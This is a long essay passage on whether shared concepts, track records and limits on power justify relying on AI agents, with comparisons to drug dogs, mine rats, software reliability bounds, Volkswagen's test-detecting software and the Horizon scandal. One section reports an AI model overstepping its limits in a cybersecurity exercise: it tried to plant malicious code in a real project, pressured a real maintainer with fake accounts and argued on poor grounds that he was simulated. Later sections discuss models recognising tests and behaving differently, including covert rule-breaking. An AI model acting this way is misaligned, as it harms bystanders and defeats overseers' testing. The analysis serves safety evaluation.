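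In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the task to language models, including some that also take images. They used the same number of objects and gathered 4.7 million choices. The choices yielded 66 scales, which people could interpret. The scales also corresponded to patterns of activity in several regions of the human brain, including some that respond to faces and places. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' concepts are "not identical" to human ones but have fundamental similarities with them.

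People do not fully agree on this task either, which limits any model to predicting about 68% of their choices, according to *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025). Guessing would match one time in three. The concepts drawn from a language model in that study fell short of the 68% ceiling, and models that learn only from images can fall much further short. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) split the scales of 162 such models into those that recurred in other models and those found in only one. The recurring half predicted human choices 42% of the time and the other half 37%. The recurring scales were also the easiest for people to interpret.

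*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) tested narrow and broad distinctions separately, because overall scores don't show where models and people disagree. When the choice depended on the boundary of a single class, ordinary image classifiers matched people about as well as people matched each other. When it involved broadly different categories, the models' agreement with people was between 36% and 57%, compared with 62% among people. One classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a now superseded language model that also takes images, did only about as well as the better vision models, or slightly better.

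Muttenthaler and colleagues then trained a "teacher" model to imitate human choices and used its judgements to retrain the others. The retrained models scored 66% to 69% on the broad distinctions. That is higher than the agreement between individual people, which is possible because the majority's choice counted as the right answer. More importantly for safety, the models also improved at tasks they hadn't been retrained to do. Given one labelled example of each class, they classified new images more accurately in 32 of 40 comparisons. On photographs that tend to fool AI models but not people, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. This is some of the best evidence that human concepts are useful to a machine even where they aren't necessary, since a model that groups lizards with plants may work well on familiar images but fail on an unfamiliar reptile.

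*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with people, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in space. The researchers grouped points that lay close together and compared the groups with human categories, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. They did much worse at typicality. People think a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, but in most models the distance between an item and its category correlated at less than 0.2 with people's ratings.

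The study also measured how efficiently the categories summarised the items, using the formula L = I(X;C) + βD. I(X;C) is the number of bits of information that an item's category gives about which item it is. If eight animals form two groups of four, learning an animal's group halves the possibilities, which gives one bit. Four groups of two would give two bits. D is the average squared distance of items from the centre of their group, so it falls as the groups get smaller and tighter, and its weight, β, was set to 1. A low L means that a few groups capture most of the differences between items, and the models' groups always had a lower L than the human categories. Shani and colleagues suggest that people keep untidy categories because these help them reason flexibly.

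The comparison favours the models, though that may still be true. D measures distances between a model's own points, and the grouping method chooses groups that make those distances small. Human categories were not fitted to the points, so they were likely to do worse. The study also left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because it needed access to their internal numbers. And a model whose points for "penguin" and "bird" are far apart may still answer correctly that a penguin is an unusual bird. The typicality result is a reason to expect differences inside the category, where people don't think to check, but it is weak evidence of how large those differences are in the models of late 2026.

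Some differences have an obvious source in experience. A model trained only on text has processed many descriptions of roses, for example, but has never smelled one. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words. Models trained only on text matched people on the features of a concept that do not depend on the senses or on movement, but not on those that do.

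Large language models learn from text that people wrote, so their concepts of everyday objects are probably closer to ours than a dog's are. People who rely safely on dogs are therefore probably doing so across a wider gap in concepts than most users of AI models face. However, models can also learn things that no human text contains.

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In the 2025 paper *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its internal representations for concepts that human games did not seem to contain. They kept the ones they could teach to another program by example, and showed four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated them, with AlphaZero's moves. All four then did better at finding AlphaZero's moves in new positions. People can evidently learn some concepts that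 no person had before. But Schut's team had discarded the concepts they could not teach to a program, so nobody knows how much of AlphaZero's chess is beyond human players. This hardly matters for safety, because AlphaZero can only play chess.

### Whether concepts must come before values

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that shared concepts have to come before shared values. A young child who watches someone pour juice from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one believes there is now more juice. The child and an adult may both want to share the juice fairly and still be unable to agree on how, because the child has no concept of volume.

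Speaking the same language does not guarantee sharing the same concepts. Rane and colleagues recall the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's story of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" and point towards a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and further pointing would not show which. An AI model might likewise use the word "harm" wherever people normally would and mean something slightly different by it.

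Their examples of machines that went wrong are less clear than the philosophy. An image classifier that learned to call an animal a wolf when there was snow behind it resembles Clever Hans, but researchers had deliberately trained it badly to see whether people would notice. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. American crash investigators found that its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The missing concept contributed to the death, but the designers had that concept themselves and left it out of the system, much as a programmer might forget that a licence plate can read NULL.

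The more exact argument is in Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. It concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what people want by watching what they do. The machine considers various reward functions R, each of which assigns scores to outcomes according to how much the person might value them. It then uses Bayes' rule to judge how probable each one is, given the observed behaviour ζ:

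P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) P(R) / P(ζ)

To calculate P(ζ | R), the machine usually assumes that the person knows where each action leads. Rane and colleagues drop this assumption. Their machine estimates P(R, T̃ | ζ), inferring both R and the person's construal T̃, the simplified picture of the world the person plans with.

In one example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she could reach by cutting through an unlocked building, but she doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who overlooks what she doesn't know will conclude that she likes fast food.

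An invented example shows how badly the observer can misjudge Alice's preference. Suppose a machine watches her make three trips. On the first, both places open onto the street and she chooses the bakery. On the other two, the bakery is behind an unlocked building and she buys fast food. She goes to her favourite 95% of the time when she thinks she can reach both, and the machine starts by treating the two possible preferences as equally likely. If it assumes that she knows about the unlocked buildings, the probability of the three trips is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.002, if she prefers the bakery, and 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.045, if she prefers fast food. It therefore assigns a 95% probability to her preferring fast food. If it instead starts with even odds that she doesn't know about the buildings, it assigns a 91% probability to her preferring the bakery.

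The study's simulations, on small maps of blocks and passages, gave the same result. The machine that ignored construals was confidently wrong about a walker who reached the preferred goal on only one map in three, while the machine that inferred them was right. A hundred human participants who watched the same routes also took into account what the walker might not have noticed. Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on the loss from ignoring construals. It is proportional to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight a planner gives each later step relative to the one before. The factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. This is a worst case, but it suggests that mistakes about concepts could matter most for AI agents that plan far ahead.

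However, the machine that understood Alice did not share her picture of the town. Its picture included the fact that the building was unlocked, which she did not know. It got her tastes right because it could represent the town both as she saw it and as it was. The argument therefore shows that an AI that learns values needs to be able to model human concepts, which is a weaker requirement than thinking in them. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (Takahashi, 2026) reaches a similar position from a general theory of disagreement, and describes alignment between different ways of representing the world as "processability, not agreement". On this view, people and AI need a dependable way to translate between their representations, which can remain different. The proposal is theoretical, and nobody has yet shown that such translation works for an advanced AI.

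The argument about Alice does not apply to every kind of reliance either. A narcotics dog or a payroll program does not have to work out what the people relying on it value, because a trainer or programmer defined the job and then checked that the dog or program did it. An AI system with a job as fixed as that can be safe without learning anyone's values, so the argument does not apply to it.

AI agents seldom have a job so fully specified. Someone who asks an agent to clear out old files relies on it to know which files they would consider rubbish, and a model that learns from people's preferences can misread those preferences as easily as an observer can misread Alice's trips. The concern in Rane and colleagues is therefore serious for the systems that matter most to the argument from precedent.

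### A model that knew better

Even a model that has the relevant human concept may not act on it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran cybersecurity exercises in which the models had access to the real internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise (AISI 2026). No harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs.

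Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", so it might have mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this explanation in simulations without internet access. They took a summary of the model's work up to the moment before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. In some runs they let the model continue its task, and in others they asked it directly about the maintainer and about what the exercise allowed.

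After about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still went ahead every time, even with all 16 additions. Järviniemi and colleagues compared seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI and found a gap between answers and conduct in six of them. The size of the gap depended on the question. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three of the models.

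An agent does not always use the information available to it. When asked, Mythos 5 could tell a bystander from a part of the exercise, but while working it often did not consider the possibility of harm at all. At other times it argued, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument that the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured finishing the task, but they lacked the training details needed to confirm it.

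All these results come from cybersecurity exercises, where the task is to attack something, and the models may behave better elsewhere. Later Claude models also attacked much less often in a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the later models suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

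In this incident, Mythos 5 could correctly apply the concepts of a real person and a permitted target, but it attacked anyway. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that shared concepts will make AI safe. Shared concepts may still be necessary for shared values, but they are not enough. Defenders of the argument from precedent can fairly reply that they always meant to judge agents by conduct. That means they can't rely on the easiest check of whether an agent has understood its limits, which is to ask it.

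When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. This plain prohibition had more effect than the 16 pieces of evidence about a real person. A prohibition might work on a dog too, but few people would keep a dog that still bit strangers three times in 25 after its owner had told it not to.

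## Testing and track record as a substitute for looking inside

People who rely on an opaque agent can usually judge it only by its track record in tests and in use. Predicting what the agent will do next from a clean record assumes that there have been enough trials for failures to show up, that the trials resemble the conditions of use, and that the agent behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. A learner driver with a clean record may have driven only twice, practised only in an empty car park, or kept to the speed limit only while the examiner was in the car.

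None of these assumptions is about the agent's concepts, so testing is the most natural support for premise 3 of the argument from precedent, the claim that what makes reliance safe lies outside the agent's internal representations.

### Drug dogs in court

In 2006 a sheriff's officer in Florida, William Wheetley, stopped Clayton Harris's truck for an expired licence plate. Wheetley's dog Aldo, who could detect five drugs, alerted at the driver's door handle. Wheetley found none of the five in the truck, but he found 200 pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches and other ingredients for making methamphetamine. He stopped Harris again while Harris was out on bail. Aldo alerted at the same door, and Wheetley found nothing of interest. The Florida Supreme Court held that Aldo's first alert could not justify the search. The court said police always had to produce records of a dog's work in the field,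 including how often the dog had alerted and officers had then found nothing.

The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Florida v. Harris* (2013). Justice Elena Kagan's opinion treats controlled tests as better evidence of a dog's reliability than field records. If a dog walks past a car full of drugs without alerting, the officer does not search it and nobody learns of the mistake. If the dog alerts and the officer finds nothing, the drugs may be well hidden, or the dog may have smelled drugs that were there earlier. In a controlled test, the testers know where the drugs are. Courts may therefore presume that an alert justifies a search if a genuine organisation has certified the dog in a controlled setting, or if the dog has recently passed a training programme that tested it. Defendants can still challenge the tests or try to show that the handler cued the dog.

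Kagan was right that tests are easier to score than fieldwork, but people rely on the dog in the field. Aldo had always found the drugs in his weekly exercises, but his handler, Wheetley, had hidden them himself and so knew where Aldo ought to alert. Harris's lawyers didn't raise the shortage of blind tests, in which the handler doesn't know the answer, until the case reached the Supreme Court, which was too late. The UNC School of Government's *Alert by a Trained or Certified Drug Dog Normally Provides Probable Cause* notes that nobody seems to regulate or standardise the training and testing of drug dogs, so programmes may vary greatly.

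Two years before the ruling, Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, tested the effect of handlers' expectations. Eighteen teams, each a handler with a drug or explosives dog, made eight short searches each, 144 in all. In some searches, the researchers told the handlers that a piece of paper marked the hidden scent. They had hidden no drugs or explosives, so all 225 alerts the handlers called were wrong. *Cueing and Probable Cause* (Ensminger and Papet, 2011) reports that there were alerts in 85% of the searches and that only one team never alerted. The paper markers drew more alerts than hidden sausages and tennis balls did, which suggests that the handlers misled the dogs more than the sausages and balls did, much as people had unknowingly cued Clever Hans.

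The experiment had weaknesses. To keep up the deception, an experimenter briefly set down sealed bags of marijuana and gunpowder in each room, and Ensminger and Papet object that some of the smell may have stayed behind. Nobody filmed the searches, so it is impossible to know how often a dog responded to its handler and how often the handler reported an alert the dog had not given. The handlers also believed something was hidden, whereas an officer at a traffic stop usually has only a hunch. Ensminger and Papet still conclude that every programme should include searches with nothing to find.

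*Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* (DeChant, Ford and Hall, 2020) followed this up without deceiving anyone. Twenty professional and 39 sport teams searched three areas, the last of them empty. The researchers told some handlers that exactly two scents were hidden and told the others nothing. The two groups gave false alerts about equally often, which seems to count against the earlier result. But the informed handlers expected to find something in the last area as much as the others did, so the information may not have changed their beliefs. Forty percent of the professional teams gave a false alert in the empty area.

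A drug dog and its handler work as a unit, so a test in which the handler knows the answer doesn't measure how well the team performs when it stops cars. Blind tests are a cheap way to fix this problem, which has nothing to do with the dog's concept of cocaine.

### Mines and marker pens

APOPO (2025), an organisation that trains African pouched rats to smell landmines, reported that 20 of the 24 rats it had brought to Cambodia passed an accreditation test that December. Two Cambodian mine-clearance bodies oversaw the test, which followed the International Mine Action Standards and took place under working conditions. This arrangement is stronger than Aldo's weekly exercises because outsiders decide whether the animal has passed.

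An accreditation test cannot match a real minefield in every way. On one training field, five rats found an average of 97.8% of the mines while trainers rewarded each correct find with food. When the food stopped, the rats' accuracy fell substantially. In a real minefield, nobody knows straight away whether a find is correct, so a trainer who rewards it may be rewarding a mistake. A rat may therefore work differently in a test where it gets food for correct finds, even though it has no wish to mislead its examiners.

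Since the Second World War, people have disagreed about whether dogs can be trusted to find mines. *In Dogs We Trust?* (Kirk 2013) describes two investigations in the 1950s. The anatomist Solly Zuckerman concluded for the British that dogs were of no practical use for finding mines, while the parapsychologist J. B. Rhine concluded for the Americans that they could be trusted with the right training. The two men visited each other's projects and shared techniques. Kirk traces their disagreement to the bond between dog and handler, which Zuckerman tried to eliminate as a source of error and Rhine tried to use. When Zuckerman repeated his verdict in 1982, Peter Norbury, who had commanded a platoon of mine dogs in the war, cited his intact feet as proof that Zuckerman was wrong. Testimony like Norbury's favors the dogs, because soldiers whose dogs had missed a mine were less likely to survive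 to give theirs.

*Explosive detection canines in the field* (Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test of 56 working teams at three American sites, using a published certification standard and some more realistic searches. The standard requires a team to detect 90% of the explosives with a false alert rate below 10%. None of the 54 teams that completed at least a full day met it. The best team found 88%, with 6% false alerts. The dogs worked long days, often in the heat, and some of the explosives are hard for trainers to obtain, so the teams may do better in ordinary work.

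The pattern of mistakes is more informative than the pass rate. At one site, where the testers had taped the parcels shut, the dogs found one of the explosives 5% of the time on the first day and 67% on the second. Many handlers said they normally trained with untaped boxes, although few real parcel bombs would be left open. The dogs gave false alerts most often on Sharpie marker pens, which trainers use to label their containers, and anti-static bags, which they use to store explosives. Some dogs may therefore have learned to respond to the smell of training materials as well as explosives, and a test with labelled containers would have hidden this.

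The eight strongest teams averaged 79% on the standard and 86% on the realistic searches, and weak teams mostly did poorly on both. Karpinsky and colleagues suggest that the standard may predict performance in the field. It may, but the handlers knew they were being scored during the realistic searches too.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose that an agent fails with the same probability p in every trial, and that the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A careful tester wants to know how large p could be without making a clean record surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5%, the largest such p satisfies

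(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a dog makes no mistakes in 300 searches, its handler can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. The true rate may be much lower, but the handler would need more searches to show that.

For a machine that runs continuously, hours take the place of trials. Aviation regulators want failures that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. A year has about 8,766 hours, so one machine would need about 340,000 years, and a thousand machines running side by side would need 340 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time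 Software* (1993) that such testing is infeasible. They also considered having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. That would help a great deal if the versions failed independently, but nobody could establish that they did without an equally impossible amount of testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini came to a similar view in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayes' rule. Suppose a tester begins with no idea of a program's failure rate λ and watches it run for t hours without failing. The tester's beliefs about λ now have the density t·e^(−λt). The probability of surviving s more hours at a given rate is e^(−λs), and averaging this over the tester's beliefs gives t/(t + s). After a thousand hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of running for another thousand without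 failing and only a 10% chance of running for another nine thousand. A tester needs grounds from outside the test to be more confident than this.

Even these bounds may be too generous. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that failure rates suit hardware, whose parts wear out or break at random, but mislead when engineers apply them to software. A software fault is a design mistake that causes the same failure whenever the same circumstances arise. Engineers can still measure a failure rate, because those circumstances arise more or less at random, but the rate holds only for the mix of inputs that the testers used, and repeating an input adds no evidence. A calculator that has correctly added two and two a billion times may still get three and three wrong. Khlaaf wants developers to define the conditions in which a system is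 meant to work, and then ask what could go wrong within them. Nobody has defined such conditions for general-purpose AI models, and Khlaaf considers their safety intractable to evaluate until somebody does.

The more harm a failure could do, the lower the failure rate must be. Where testing cannot show a low enough rate, engineers add other evidence. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) lists the main kinds used in software security. Programmers review one another's code, and static analysis tools infer properties of a program from its text. Formal methods prove that a program, or a model of it, meets a specification. Outside evaluators check complex products for buyers who could not do so themselves. Most of this involves someone looking inside, so critical software such as an autopilot is a poor example of reliance on behaviour alone, even though the passengers have not read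 its code.

### A car that recognised the test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. Laboratories run these tests with the car on rollers, following a fixed schedule of speeds. The software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure to detect a test, and then turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

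More laboratory tests would only have added to the misleading record. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They did not need to read the software, which supports testing from outside. But for more than a year Volkswagen attributed the results to technical problems. In *How They Did It* (2017), Moritz Contag and colleagues examined the software and found that it compared the distance a car had covered over time with the profiles of the official tests, which is hard to explain as an innocent technical problem.

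### When courts believed the computer

The British Post Office introduced the Horizon accounting system in its branches from 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. For most of this period, English courts presumed a computer was working properly unless there was evidence it was not. Many subpostmasters insisted they had taken nothing, but the evidence that might have supported them was in error logs held by Fujitsu, the company that ran the system.

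Horizon handled most transactions correctly, as its defenders could point out, but a good average is little help in judging a disputed case. Suppose that each year, among 10,000 branches, software faults create a large false shortfall in 20 and thieves create a real one in another 20. The software is then free of serious faults in 99.8% of branches, yet half of the people it implicates are innocent. A court needs to know how common software faults are compared with theft, which the overall error rate doesn't show.

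In December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office*, the judge Peter Fraser found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. He described the original version as "not remotely robust". Experts in that case had examined Fujitsu's records of known errors, which few defendants had seen. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024. The American presumption in favour of a certified drug dog resembles the English one in favour of a computer, and its fairness depends just as much on whether a defendant can get the evidence needed to rebut it.

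### Models that suspect a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write code that detected when a car was being tested. AI models can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, because they train on huge amounts of text, some of it about AI testing, and many tests look artificial. This ability is called evaluation awareness.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The score is the probability of rating a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment would score 1. Both the models and the people had the advantage of knowing what to look for, and these models are now old.

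Developers' system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models, provide some evidence that models think about whether they are being tested even when nobody asks. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reported that the model showed signs of suspecting a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. The testing organisation Apollo Research saw so many such signs in early trials of Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) that it gave no formal assessment of the model's alignment. In November 2026, OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. It scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which is less reassuring if the newer model recognised more of the tests.

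Models can behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow rules against deception, and its rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13% to 0.4%. After training, the model's written reasoning also mentioned more often that it was being tested. They found causal evidence that awareness of a test reduced covert actions and that unawareness increased them, and they could not rule out that greater awareness explained part of the improvement.

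The rule of three shows how much damage this can do to a track record. Suppose that a model recognises a fraction a of its tests, behaves perfectly in those, and misbehaves with probability q whenever it believes the situation is real. Only the unrecognised tests provide any information about q, and there are (1 − a)n of them. The upper bound on q after n clean tests is therefore

3 / ((1 − a)n).

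If a model passes 3,000 tests without recognising any of them as tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1%. If it recognises nine in ten, the bound rises to 1%, and if it recognises all of them, there is no bound, however many tests there are. Testers do not know what share of tests a model recognises. Counting the transcripts in which it mentions being tested gives only a rough estimate, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

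This can happen without any intent to deceive, if the model has learned to be cautious in situations that resemble tests. Suspicion can also make a model behave worse, as in the AISI incident, when Mythos 5 argued on poor grounds that a real person was simulated. In either case, tests that a model recognises show how it behaves when it is suspicious, but people usually want to rely on it when it suspects nothing.

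### Whether running the model is enough

Shen claims that being able to run a model at will is necessary and sufficient for trusting it, while seeing inside it is neither. Shen argues that it is sufficient because someone who can run the model on any task and any data can collect the evidence needed to forecast its behaviour, though Shen concedes that this may take enormous effort in practice.

The more convincing half of Shen's argument is that testing is necessary. Programmers can trust a very simple program after reading it, but they insist on testing larger ones as well. Shen quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about a piece of code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." Nobody should deploy an AI model based only on its internal representations, and few people propose doing so.

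The argument that being able to run a model at will is enough depends on Shen's assumption that the model is a tool whose input fixes its output. If so, a model cannot behave well in a test and badly in real use when the inputs are identical. But Volkswagen's software would have satisfied this assumption too, and it behaved differently in the laboratory and on the road because the inputs differed. Being able to run a model at will is enough only if testers can also give it the inputs it will receive in use.

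Testers of a program that reads heart scans can save real scans and run them again. In late 2025 OpenAI described a similar method for chatbots, which replays past conversations and has a new model write the next reply. This is much harder with an agent, because a recorded website or colleague cannot respond properly once the new model does something different. Testers can simulate the responses, but the agent may notice the simulation, or they can let it deal with real people, who may get hurt.

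Shen also separates trust in a model from trust in whoever deploys it, and does not fully address the second. This is reasonable for a tool, but the distinction is less clear for an agent, because training can make it tend to pursue goals that its deployers did not choose.

### What inspection adds

Looking inside a system can help testers decide which tests to run, even when they would be satisfied with good behaviour. One of Shen's own examples is a classifier that recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon next to it. Once developers know this, they can predict that it will fail on sauce without a spoon, without testing it on thousands of photographs.

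Looking inside a model has a more specific use when the model can recognise tests. Anthropic's researchers looked for internal representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 related to the suspicion of being tested, suppressed them, and ran the tests again. Some kinds of misbehaviour became more frequent, so the model's good conduct had depended partly on those representations. No number of ordinary tests would have revealed this.

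The comparison is imperfect because suppressing part of a network can also damage it in ways unrelated to tests, and researchers may miss some of the representations involved. Asking the model can't replace the comparison. Dykstra points out that AI systems now write code, produce the tests for it and explain the results, so the system being examined helps produce the evidence. Their explanations are about equally fluent whether or not they are well founded.

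*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Tim Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether suppressing a model's evaluation awareness makes it behave as it would in real use. The researchers trained a model to add type hints (notes about what kind of data a piece of code handles) only when it believed it was being evaluated. Suppressing its evaluation awareness made it write code as it would in real use, even when the prompt indicated a test. The researchers could confirm this because they had trained the model to behave differently under evaluation. With a commercial model, nobody knows in advance whether its behavior differs under evaluation, or how.

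## Limited power

People who cannot show by testing that an agent almost never fails can still limit the harm from its failures. A new bank clerk may be careless or dishonest, so the bank lets her approve payments of no more than $500. An agent has limited power when there is a bound on the harm it can do before others can stop it or repair the damage.

How tightly an agent's power is limited depends on four things. The first is the largest harm it could do if nobody intervened, which is much greater for an elephant than for a terrier. The second is how fast it can do harm compared with how fast people can respond. Inspectors may have years to act against a factory that slowly pollutes a river, but a trading program can lose a fortune before anyone notices. The third is how far copies of the agent can fail or act together. The fourth is whether anybody can repair the harm afterwards, which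 is possible when a bank takes money by mistake but not when someone dies.

An agent can do well on one measure and badly on another. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update and withdrew it 78 minutes later, a quick response by most standards. By then the update had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, all for the same reason. Technicians had to restart many of them by hand, and some airlines took days to recover.

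Limited power is different from good behaviour. A muzzle prevents bites whatever the dog's temper, and a gentle mastiff without one could still kill someone. Such limits are the best support for premise 3 of the argument from precedent, that safety comes from outside the agent's internal representations, because a muzzle works equally well whatever concepts the dog has. But this depends on the dog being unable to work out how to remove the muzzle. If an agent can find the weak points in its restraints, people also rely on it not wanting to exploit them, so the limit depends partly on good behaviour.

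### What a failure may cost

Dogs do more harm than their popularity suggests. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated from a survey in the early 2000s that dogs bite about 4.5 million Americans a year, and that roughly one bite in five needs medical attention. It also counted 468 deaths from dog attacks between 2011 and 2021, an average of 43 a year, with a high of 81 in 2021. Americans keep about 90 million dogs, so in an average year about one dog in two million kills somebody.

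The deaths are irreversible, but dogs do well on the other three measures. A dog rarely kills more than one person, bystanders can sometimes pull it away, and dogs in different towns don't all attack at once. No hidden fault in dogs could raise the number of deaths from 43 this year to 43 million next year.

The connection between limited power and testing is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that relying on an agent brings a benefit B each time and that a failure costs L. If the agent has come through n independent trials without failing, the rule of three puts its failure rate at no more than 3/n. At that rate, failures cost 3L/n per use on average, so reliance pays only if

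B > 3L/n, or L < nB/3.

An agent that fails once in every n/3 uses brings a benefit of about nB/3 between failures, so relying on it is worthwhile only if a failure does less harm than that. Littlewood and Strigini's Bayesian method gives an average failure rate of about 1/n instead of 3/n, which would raise the limit to nB. Possible losses range from a torn sleeve to a ruined country, so this factor of three hardly matters.

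The benefits and clean records in this table are invented, but they are of plausible sizes.

| Agent and failure | Benefit per use (B) | Clean uses (n) | Most a failure may cost (nB/3) | What it could cost (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet dog: a serious bite | $10 a day | 1,000 days | $3,300 | $69,000 |
| Payment program: one wrong payment | $0.20 | 30 million | $2 million | $500 |
| Payment program: a whole day's payments wrong | $0.20 | 30 million | $2 million | $500 million |
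| AI agent: a major cyberattack | $1,000 a task | 100,000 tasks | $33 million | $1 billion |
| AI agent: irreversible harm to the whole world | $1,000 a task | 100,000 tasks | $33 million | over $100 trillion |

The dog's own record is not enough to justify relying on it. The $69,000 is about what American insurers paid on an average dog-injury claim in 2024, and three years without incident with one dog are too few to rule out a bite that expensive. Owners can, however, rely on the record of other dogs. Insurers paid about $1.57 billion on such claims in 2024, or less than five cents a day for each dog in the country. Valuing each of 43 deaths at $13 million, close to the figure American transport officials use, adds less than two cents. Many bites never reach an insurer, but the true cost would have to be more than a hundred times higher to outweigh a benefit of $10 a day.

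People could learn the bite rate so precisely only because society could survive millions of bites. Limited power therefore makes each failure less harmful and lets people observe enough failures to estimate the failure rate well.

The payment program passes easily if it can only get single payments wrong, but fails badly if one fault can misdirect a million payments of $500 in a day. The bank can solve this without improving the program, by making it stop after paying out $1 million until a person has checked the totals. A failure then costs at most $1 million, which is within the limit. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lacked an effective cap of this kind on 1 August 2012. Its staff had left old code on one of eight servers, and the code bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes, losing the firm more than $460 million. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning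 an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

For the AI agent, a loss of $1 billion would require three million clean tasks. That figure is one of the thresholds for systemic risk in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*; the other, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, is more than 50 deaths from a single incident. A loss of $100 trillion, which is less than the world produces in a year, would require 300 billion clean tasks. A million agents finishing one task a day would need more than 800 years, and any tasks they recognised as tests would not count. Even this calculation is too favourable to the agent, because averaging losses against benefits assumes that someone survives to receive the benefits.

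The calculation can be too strict. An airline pilot with 10,000 safe flights, each worth $20,000 to the passengers, passes only if a crash costs less than $67 million, and a crash that kills 300 people costs far more. People are still right to fly, because they also have the record of other pilots, a second pilot in the cockpit, and a good understanding of what pilots want, including to land safely. An agent that fails the calculation may still be safe, but people can't establish that from its clean record alone. They need another kind of evidence or a lower L.

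### A market that fell too fast

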